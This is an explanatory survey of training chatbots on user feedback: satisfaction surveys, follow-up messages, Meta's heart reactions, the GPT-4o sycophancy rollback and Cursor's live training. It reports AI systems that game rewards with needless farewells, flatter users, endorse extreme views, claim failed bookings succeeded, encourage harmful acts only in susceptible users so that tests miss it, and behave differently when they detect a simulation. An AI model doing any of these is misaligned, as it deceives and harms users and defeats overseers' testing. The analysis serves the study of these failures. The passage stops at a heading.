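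Users can make the survey rarer by setting `feedbackSurveyRate` to a probability between 0 and 1, or switch it off by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEEDBACK_SURVEY=1`. Turning off the program's usage reporting also turns off the survey. Companies that block this traffic can restore the survey and send the ratings only to their own records. Claude Code also has a separate kind of survey, described in Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization*, which employers can use to ask their staff about their use of Claude. Those answers go to the employer, and the questions appear only at natural breaks in the work.

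Some users find Anthropic's own question annoying. In *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a user complains that it appears "mid-flow" and explains how to turn it off, though one post can't show how many people feel the same way. Amazon's experiment with a voice assistant found little harm from occasional questions, but its customers weren't interrupted while programming. Annoyance can also distort the ratings. People who use Claude Code all day see the question most often and have the most reason to turn it off, and once they do, the average no longer includes their opinions.

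## Reading satisfaction from the user's next message

Surveys like Claude Code's interrupt people, but users often judge a reply unprompted in whatever they type next. They rephrase the request, correct a mistake, complain, say thanks or change the subject. All of these reactions are ambiguous, as some messages to the online shop's chatbot show:

| Customer's next message | Likely meaning | Other possible meaning |
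|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing: "A lamp for a *small* desk" | The suggestions were wrong | The customer has just measured the desk and wants something else |
| Correction: "No, it arrived on Tuesday" | The chatbot got the date wrong | The customer gave the wrong date earlier |
| Complaint: "This is ridiculous" | The reply was bad | The courier was bad |
| Thanks: "OK, thanks" | The problem is solved | The customer is politely giving up |
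| New subject: "Do you sell bulbs?" | The problem is solved | The customer has given up on the first question |

Outsiders judge a reply differently when they can see the user's next message. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, had crowdworkers score 100 film recommendations, some with the user's follow-up and some without. In one example, a user who wants something light but thought-provoking is offered *The Matrix* and answers that this isn't what they had in mind. With the follow-up, the median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56 out of 100, and the correlation between usefulness scores and two experts' ratings of user satisfaction rose from 0.55 to 0.66. With 100 recommendations, that rise could be due to chance. When GPT-3.5 did the same task, the correlation didn't improve (0.45 without the follow-up, 0.41 with it). Some workers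 also scored irrelevant recommendations as relevant because the user had accepted them.

### BlenderBot and the reactions it was chosen to provoke

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use these reactions at scale in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They labelled 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta put online in 2022, as good or bad by a simple rule about the user's next message. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. The unchanged BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction.

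Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

| What counted as a good reaction | Lead | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (BlenderBot's usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user wrote back at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
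| Positive tone, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joy, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that keep people talking produced the most controversy and no gain in quality. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot was provoking users into replying again. Choosing for long answers gave the largest gain, but perhaps also more unfriendliness, since angry users can also write 20 words. Choosing for joy halved the controversial replies, though the researchers note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. All four rules made BlenderBot ask for information more often.

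The percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per row. With that many replies, the fall from 17% to 8.5% is unlikely to be chance, the rise to 24.5% is borderline, and the rise in unfriendliness from 9% to 12.5% could easily be chance. The researchers didn't deploy the new versions, so nobody knows whether real users would have written longer or happier messages.

### How often users give feedback

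Later studies use the content of the message instead of its length or mood. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two large public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from a site where people try out and compare models, so it has more trick questions and shorter conversations.

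The researchers sorted each message after the first into six classes: praise, no feedback, and four kinds of negative feedback. The negative kinds are rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for something the reply left out. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and agreed well on whether a message contained feedback (κ = 0.70).

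Feedback was more common later in a conversation. In WildChat, 30 of 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onward. In LMSYS, the share rose from 43 of 74 to 24 of 25. People who get what they want tend to leave, so the long conversations are mostly those that needed fixing. The increase therefore doesn't mean that users become less satisfied as they go on.

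Other researchers counted feedback in WildChat and got very different answers. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, and Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, both had language models do the sorting. Leaving out opening messages, the results were:

| Study | Who sorted the messages | Follow-ups containing feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers | 92% |
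| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o | 45%, including requests repeated unchanged |
| Peng and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | 18% |

Part of the gap arises because nearly half of the hand-labelled messages came from late in long conversations. The definitions also conflict. If a user asks "Can you say more about the second option?", Liu and colleagues could count the message as negative because the reply left something out, while Peng and colleagues could count it as positive because the user is engaged. A reward based on one scheme would therefore discourage some of the replies that the other encourages. The studies do agree that praise is rare, at under 2% of follow-ups in both automatic counts.

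Automatic sorting is also unreliable. Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with instructions and worked examples, then tested it on their hand-labelled conversations. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. At least 63% of all the messages contained feedback, so flagging every message would have been about as precise and missed nothing.

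### Training on what users complained about

Unlike a thumbs-down, a complaint often identifies what was wrong. To test whether this helps in training, Liu and colleagues took replies that GPT-4o-mini had flagged as drawing negative feedback and had the same model write better ones. It was given only the original request in one version, and also the old reply and the user's complaint in the other. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new replies, using 20,000 conversations each time. As a control, they did the same with new replies to randomly chosen requests.

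They tested the results on MTBench, 80 short two-part questions written by people for the purpose, and on WildBench, which consists of longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 scored the answers. With WildChat as the source, the scores were:

| Training replies | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
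| To random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| To criticised requests, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| To criticised requests, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint raised Vicuna's and Mistral's scores on MTBench but lowered them on WildBench. With LMSYS as the source, it raised Vicuna's MTBench score, did not change Mistral's, and again lowered both models' WildBench scores.

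Liu and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The training may fix common failures, which helps with easy questions but not hard ones. It may also teach a model to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed, which helps with vague requests but hurts with precise ones. For example, if a user asks for a summary and then says "as a table, please", the improved reply is a table, so the model learns to answer a request for a summary with a table. WildBench requests tend to spell out what the user wants, and a model that adds its own guesses follows them less closely.

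Another of their results supports the second explanation. They used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new reply for LMSYS. Given only the original request, it preferred the reply written with the complaint 19% of the time. Given the complaint as well, it preferred that reply 48% of the time. The replies written with the complaint fit the second message at the expense of the first. A third possibility is that GPT-4o-mini wrote worse replies when its prompt included a weaker model's answer, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the complaint.

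Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that doesn't rewrite the reply. It asks how likely the model would have been to write each word of its reply if it had known what the user would say next. The training signal for a word is

A = log(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet", and objects that they wanted only yes or no. Suppose the model assigns the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 without the objection in its context and 0.15 with it. Then A = log(0.15/0.6) = −1.39, and training makes the comma less likely. If the user had asked an unrelated question, the two probabilities would be nearly equal and A would be close to zero. The method therefore doesn't need a classifier to decide which messages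 are feedback.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Its score rose on all five tests, for example from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. Training on 14,000 random conversations produced smaller gains and lowered the score for hard maths and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. These results show that follow-ups can improve a model, but they don't overturn the earlier result, because WildBench wasn't among the tests. Neither research team asked users whether they liked the trained models better.

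### How often users push back

Programmers often object to what coding agents do. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. With interruptions included, the figure was 50%.

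Two people labelled the same 90 messages for whether the user was pushing back, and they agreed on 94% of them. The language model that labelled the full collection matched the agreed human labels 79% of the time. The true rate of pushback would be about 25% if all the model's errors were false alarms, about 67% if all were misses, and 43% if the model were equally accurate on messages with and without pushback.

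A session can also go well despite pushback. Another language model rated 87.5% of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found a similar pattern in 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. About half contained some friction, defined as anything that slows the user down, including the user's own vague requests. When users corrected the problem directly, 62% of the conversations ended productively, and when they challenged the model's reasoning, 82% did. A correction is therefore better evidence about the reply before it than about the whole conversation. A company that rewarded only conversations without corrections would penalise many that ended well.

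Users also push back when the assistant is right. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, looked at WildChat replies that clearly disputed or endorsed something the user had said, and had a language model judge whether the assistant's position was correct:

| Assistant's reply | Users who pushed back |
|---|---|
| Disputes the user, correctly | 19.3% |
| Disputes the user, incorrectly | 23.8% |
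| Endorses the user, correctly | 7.2% |
| Endorses the user, incorrectly | 12.2% |

Suppose a company subtracts one point whenever a user pushes back. The assistant then loses an average of 0.19 points when it correctly disputes a user and 0.12 when it wrongly agrees, so the reward favours agreeing with users who are mistaken. The incentive may be weaker in practice, because Huang selected very clear disagreements. In a random sample of 50 disagreements, only 8 to 10% of users pushed back.

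Refusals cause a similar problem. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. They found 572 such complaints among about 186,000 training examples and corrected the labels. Without this correction, their smaller reward model scored the proper refusal higher in only 28.5% of the test cases that called for one. With it, the figure was 90.4%. However, on harmless requests, the share of cases where the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97% to 72%. Correcting 0.3% of the labels was therefore enough to change how the reward model scored refusals, and a company that trained on raw complaints might not notice the problem.

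Praise can be just as misleading. Liu and colleagues found that many LMSYS users who praised a reply were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and used the praise to encourage it to continue. This is one reason their method of rewriting replies uses only negative feedback.

### Silent users and private conversations

The main advantage of using the next message is that it is available much more often than survey answers. Amazon could ask users for feedback on only one Alexa request in 10,000, and surveys in commercial products reached 6 to 8% of conversations. Jin and colleagues report that WildChat conversations average 2.54 turns. Every reply except the last in a conversation is followed by a user message, so about 61% of replies have one, and users don't have to answer a question. Coding tools also get a similar signal from the edits that programmers keep or discard.

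The missing 39% are not a random sample, because the last reply is the one that either solved the problem or made the user give up. BlenderBot's continuation rule counted leaving as failure, while Intercom's assumed resolutions count it as success. Both rules are wrong for some users, and a method that relies on the next message can't identify them when they don't send one.

Users can also keep writing without saying that they are dissatisfied. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who disliked its flattery and skipped those parts of its replies, and others who moved to a competitor. Other users don't know that anything is wrong. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) call a failure invisible if the user doesn't react to it, and note that such users may even thank the AI. Better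 classifiers would help with misread complaints, but not when users don't complain.

Collecting the signal also means reading people's conversations. An Alexa user who answers "no" knows they are giving feedback, while someone who types "that's not what I meant" is only trying to get a better answer. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat's users opted in. The developers in SWE-chat also opted in, and Baumann and colleagues used automatic tools to try to remove their names, email addresses and passwords before publication. Asking for consent brings back some of the nonresponse bias the method was meant to avoid, since people who agree to share their logs may differ from those who don't. The developers in SWE-chat, for instance, were early adopters working on public code.

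Shao and colleagues avoided handling private conversations by having Anthropic run their questions through a tool that labels conversations automatically and passes on only group totals and descriptions. This protects users better than publishing logs, but the researchers couldn't open a Claude.ai conversation to check whether the tool had labeled it correctly.

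## Reaction buttons as reward at Meta and OpenAI

Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on users' reactions to individual replies, such as a heart or a thumbs-down. These reactions are easier to interpret than typed messages because they show more clearly which reply the user means and whether they liked it. Meta published its method and results in detail, and OpenAI explained why it withdrew an update within days of releasing it.

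### Why Meta chose the heart

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. The paper calls hearts implicit feedback, although users leave them deliberately.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check that link they used *retention*, which here means that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. They compared retention with users' reactions on the first day, allowing for differences such as how many prompts each user had sent:

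| First-day reaction | Change in the odds of staying, per 10 percentage points more of it |
|---|---|
| Heart | +8% |
| Thumbs up | +5% |
| Thumbs down | −7% |

The odds are the probability of staying divided by the probability of leaving. If 40% of users would otherwise stay, the odds are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Raising them by 8% gives 0.72, so 41.9% stay.

Retention is a useful check because it records what people do over weeks without asking them anything. But it measures users, not individual replies. Someone who already enjoys talking to chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, even if no particular reply caused either. The comparison between reactions is also rough, since a rise of 10 percentage points may be far more unusual for one reaction than for another.

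### A million examples

Users left a heart on about 0.1% of replies. The training data contained a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. If those were all different replies, they came from about

100,000/0.001 = 100 million messages

although fewer would do if the researchers repeated some examples. A random million messages would have contained only about 1,000 hearts, and a model could have been right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one.

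Each example consisted of up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the chatbot's reply and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for no heart. Han and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to predict the label. They call its output P[Love].

Raising the share of hearts from 0.1% to 10% inflates these predictions. The odds of a heart in the training data are (0.1/0.9)/(0.001/0.999) = 111 times the odds in real use, so a model that fits the training data well would give these results:

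| Real probability of a heart | Predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 53% |

The inflation doesn't change how replies rank, so it does no harm when the model is only used to pick the best of several. But it multiplies the odds by 111, so a prediction of 10% means about one heart in 1,000 replies. It also shrinks the ratios between scores, so a reply that is ten times as likely as average to get a heart scores only about five times as high.

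In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above a reply without one 85% of the time. But the two replies came from different conversations. Someone who has just written "thank you, you made my day" may leave a heart whatever the chatbot answers, so a model can do well on this test by recognising grateful users. A model used to train a chatbot has to recognise the better of two replies to the same prompt.

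Han and colleagues examined this problem with a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of replies. They kept one reply from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a model on these single replies. It picked the preferred reply only 3% less accurately than a model trained on the pairs. That supports the method, but the annotators had judged every reply, whereas Meta's users give feedback on only one reply in 1,000.

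The heart model gave higher scores to warm, encouraging replies and farewells. It was poor at telling true statements from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the chatbot's tone or style. It also sometimes penalised correct refusals, because users seldom leave a heart on a refusal. Peng and colleagues had found the same problem in users' complaints and reduced it by correcting labels. At Meta, filtering out the misleading examples helped only slightly, so the researchers kept them and relied on a separate safety reward.

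### Predicting hearts for ten chatbots

Meta also wanted to know before a release whether a new version would get more hearts. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the heart model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had measured in A/B tests. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between 0.80 and 0.99, but even 0.80 is strong.

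Meta could therefore use the score to block a release that would lower the number of hearts. The researchers recommend this only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the score mostly reflects a positive tone. They also warn that some signals, including retention, are much harder to predict from replies.

None of the ten versions had learned to seek heart reactions, so a good result here doesn't show what happens once a chatbot is trained on the score. The same was true of the chatbot metrics that ranked systems correctly and then rewarded copied text.

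### Three weightings

To find out, the researchers trained three versions of a larger chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three were trained with a reward model for helpfulness, which predicted expert annotators' preferences, and another for safety. Two were also trained with the heart model, weighted differently in each.

Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, the reward model picked the best, and training made similar replies more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting far from its starting point. One training run took 256 specialised processors one to two days. Users had left the hearts unprompted, and Meta did not pay them for doing so.

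| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per prompt in the A/B test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
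| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart model still ranked the versions in the right order after training. Its average score rose 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, somewhat more than the number of real hearts did.

Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. On the scale that these reward models normally use, an expert would prefer a reply that scores d higher than another with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). The aggressive version's loss of 0.25 would then mean that experts prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's loss of 0.07 would mean 52%.

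Both versions trained on hearts gave unsafe replies more often than the baseline, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. The moderate version also refused fewer acceptable requests. Both changes would occur if the chatbot had become less likely to refuse requests of any kind, which the heart model's low scores for refusals could have caused. The researchers don't state how many prompts these tests contained, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

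### How certain the gains are

In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts produce about 1,000 hearts, and chance typically moves that count by √1,000, or about 32. The moderate version's gain of 9.7% amounts to 97 extra hearts, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(1,000 + 1,097) = 90

The true gain could therefore be anywhere from 7 to 187 hearts, or from about 1% to 19%.

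This calculation, which the researchers also use, treats every prompt as independent. But Meta assigned users to versions, not single prompts, and some users leave many hearts. If everyone who left a heart left exactly two, the variance would double:

| Version | Extra hearts per million prompts | Range if prompts are independent | Range if hearts come in twos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 97 | 7 to 187 | −30 to 224 |
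| Aggressive | 280 | 186 to 374 | 148 to 412 |

The moderate version's gain could then be due to chance. The aggressive version's gain would still be significant unless users who left hearts averaged about nine each. Meta may have used more than a million prompts per version, which would narrow all these ranges.

Counting hearts per prompt also means that the rate can rise just because conversations get shorter. Suppose 1,000 conversations of ten prompts each receive ten hearts altogether, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot starts ending conversations after eight prompts and users still leave ten hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Both versions trained on hearts tended to close conversations, and they ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question as the baseline. The researchers don't report hearts per user or per conversation, which would show how much this matters.

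### Learned farewells

Users often leave a heart reaction as they say goodbye, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one example, the user greets the chatbot, and it answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the user types gibberish several times, and the aggressive version says "Bye!" every time.

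Han and colleagues treat this as reward hacking and report it only for the aggressive version. But the moderate version's farewells also nearly tripled, an increase more than half as large as the aggressive version's, though it repeated them less conspicuously.

The word "bye" explains little of the gain in hearts. If farewells get twice as many hearts as other replies, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by only about 2%, but the aggressive version gained 28%. Its replies had also become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The researchers think the change in tone explains much of the gain.

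They suggest rewarding a reply for hearts only when it also scores highly for helpfulness. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye when the user is leaving, but not when the user has just said hello.

### Hearts and satisfaction

The 0.95 correlation and the A/B test show that Meta can predict hearts and get more of them. Neither measured whether users were more satisfied. Han and colleagues say they don't claim to optimise satisfaction itself, but they also call hearts "a solid proxy" for it.

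The paper's evidence for this is its retention analysis, which implies almost no benefit from the extra hearts. The 28% gain raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If a 10-point rise is associated with 8% higher odds of staying, a 0.028-point rise is associated with odds about 0.02% higher. With 40% of new users staying, that would be about five more people in every 100,000. The real effect could be larger, because a friendlier tone might please many users who never leave a heart. It could also be negative, if people tire of a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye. The paper doesn't report whether retention changed in the A/B test.

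The heart model is also weakened by counting a missing heart as a failure. Correct and wrong answers to a tax question will both usually get no heart, so training does little to teach the model the difference between them. This is consistent with its poor performance on factual accuracy.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

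OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data, among other things. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used many rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and considered the ratings a useful addition because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

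Before the release, offline tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' apparent approval and the testers' doubts, and it released the update.

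The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was badly suited to detecting flattery. OpenAI judged such tests by thumbs ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. If users give flattering replies a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering and also raises its score in a test that counts them. The testers' impressions were the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval or on tests designed to find other faults.

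### How far the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller, more cautious account gives an "early assessment" that all the changes may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also found that memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

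Two changes can each pass tests separately but fail when combined. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one. A new thumbs reward favours the flattering reply by 2 points, and so does some other change. Either change alone leaves the honest reply 1 point ahead, but together they put the flattering reply 1 point ahead. Removing either change would have prevented the failure, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

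OpenAI could have measured how much the thumbs feedback contributed by training the same update without it, but neither account reports such a comparison. OpenAI's explanation is a plausible, informed judgment by the people who ran the training, but it is not an experimental result.

Sycophancy was already common before the April update strengthened it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

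### Whether users rate flattery higher

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people prefer such answers. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. They randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the chatbot, one instructed to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 0.46 points, or 9%, higher on a seven-point scale. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. But they felt more strongly that they had been right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

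The preference is modest for any one person. The reported margin of error implies that ratings within each group varied by about 1.4 points, so a randomly chosen rating of the flattering version would be higher than one of the critical version roughly 59% of the time. But training combines thousands of ratings, so even a weak preference can steadily push a chatbot toward flattery.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the study in *Science* under the same title, with a further experiment. The three experiments had 2,405 participants, and those who got flattering answers rated them 9 to 15% higher. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in conflicts where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so the answers they rated higher were ones that most people would consider mistaken.

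The experiments had no neutral version. Participants saw either approval or disapproval, so part of the gap may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying flattery. In the live conversations, the critical chatbot disapproved even of people who had behaved well, and they had good reason to rate it lower. The researchers had found that people often took supposedly neutral answers as approval, which makes a neutral version hard to write.

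The participants were also paid to take part in a study, unlike ChatGPT's users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 Claude.ai interactions that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or down. They used automatic classifiers to look for conversations that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. In some cases the chatbot confirmed a user's belief that they were the target of surveillance. In others it wrote romantic messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

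Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, the share was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they seemed to have acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, often because they had already expressed regret. Users can give a thumbs-down for harm they have noticed, but they have no reason to do so for a false answer they believe.

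These ratings don't prove that the risky replies caused the approval. People who want a chatbot to confirm their suspicions may rate generously, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Cheng and colleagues address that objection with random assignment, while Sharma and colleagues' data come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Together, the two studies make it likely that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would encourage some flattery and some harmful advice.

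A broader reward than thumbs ratings can remove much of the pressure toward disempowering replies. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts that invited such replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them using a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. The reward model therefore did not add the bias found in raw thumbs ratings, but it did not correct the chatbot's existing behaviour. The program that classified the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect.

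### Training on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown before the GPT-4o update that training on user feedback could go much further, producing manipulation and deception. The researchers used simulated users because repeatedly deploying a harmful chatbot to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

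A language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. The researchers labelled conversations with very high ratings thumbs-up and those with very low ratings thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on these labels, then repeated the process with the new version. Their training method doesn't need two replies to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that companies collect.

They tried four kinds of conversation, with the following results:

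| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

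The chatbot was a safety-trained version of Llama 3 that had behaved acceptably in nearly all these conversations before this further training. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In the first kind of conversation, the researchers also tried making only 2% of the users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the susceptible users from background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in that group. It still recognised them when this information did not describe them as gullible.

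Ordinary monitoring could easily miss such behaviour. Suppose 80% of users approve of the chatbot, and the harmful replies raise approval among the susceptible 2% from 80% to 100%. Overall approval rises only to 80.4%, which looks like a small improvement. A tester who reads 20 random conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98²⁰ = 0.67). Public sycophancy tests often failed to detect the change even in chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users, and those trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original chatbot. Adding a sycophancy test to the release process, as OpenAI promised, may therefore catch general flattery like GPT-4o's but miss flattery aimed at a few people.

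Williams and colleagues had another language model remove training conversations that it judged harmful, which helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the data. It also improved the chatbot's scores on the public tests, which made the remaining problem harder to find.

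The study's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies. The study shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how many real users behave that way. The researchers call their setup for advice on risky actions unrealistic because a good experience after taking the risk raised the user's later ratings. The booking case needs fewer assumptions, since any user who can't see the error message may thank the chatbot for a booking that doesn't exist.

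### OpenAI's later use of feedback

OpenAI kept using user feedback after the rollback. In its first account, it said it was revising how it collected and used feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In the second, it promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some updates early. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment".

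Neither account of the rollback explains how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits are the obvious candidate, and Meta used them to choose the heart. They might show that a chatbot annoys people, but people flattered by Cheng and colleagues' chatbot were more inclined to come back, so a sycophantic chatbot could also do well on this measure. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped them would be a better test, though it would again depend on who answers and whether they have noticed any harm.

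## Cursor training its coding agent on user behaviour

Programmers show whether an AI tool's code helped them by keeping or removing it. The code editor Cursor has used this behaviour as a reward since 2025, first for a model that suggests the next edit and later for Composer, an agent that users direct by chat. Cursor (2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build in November.

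Developers usually train coding agents in simulations of a computer with a programming project on it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on live use avoids the errors introduced by a program that plays the user. Researchers have measured these errors by replacing the simulated users in τ-bench, a customer-service test, with people.

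Live use also avoids errors in simulating the computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one and behaves differently in the simulated one. But in a simulation, Cursor can repeat the same task many times and test the code after each attempt. A real user usually makes a request once and sees one result, and Cursor has to infer from their reaction whether the code was good.

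### Accepted and rejected suggestions

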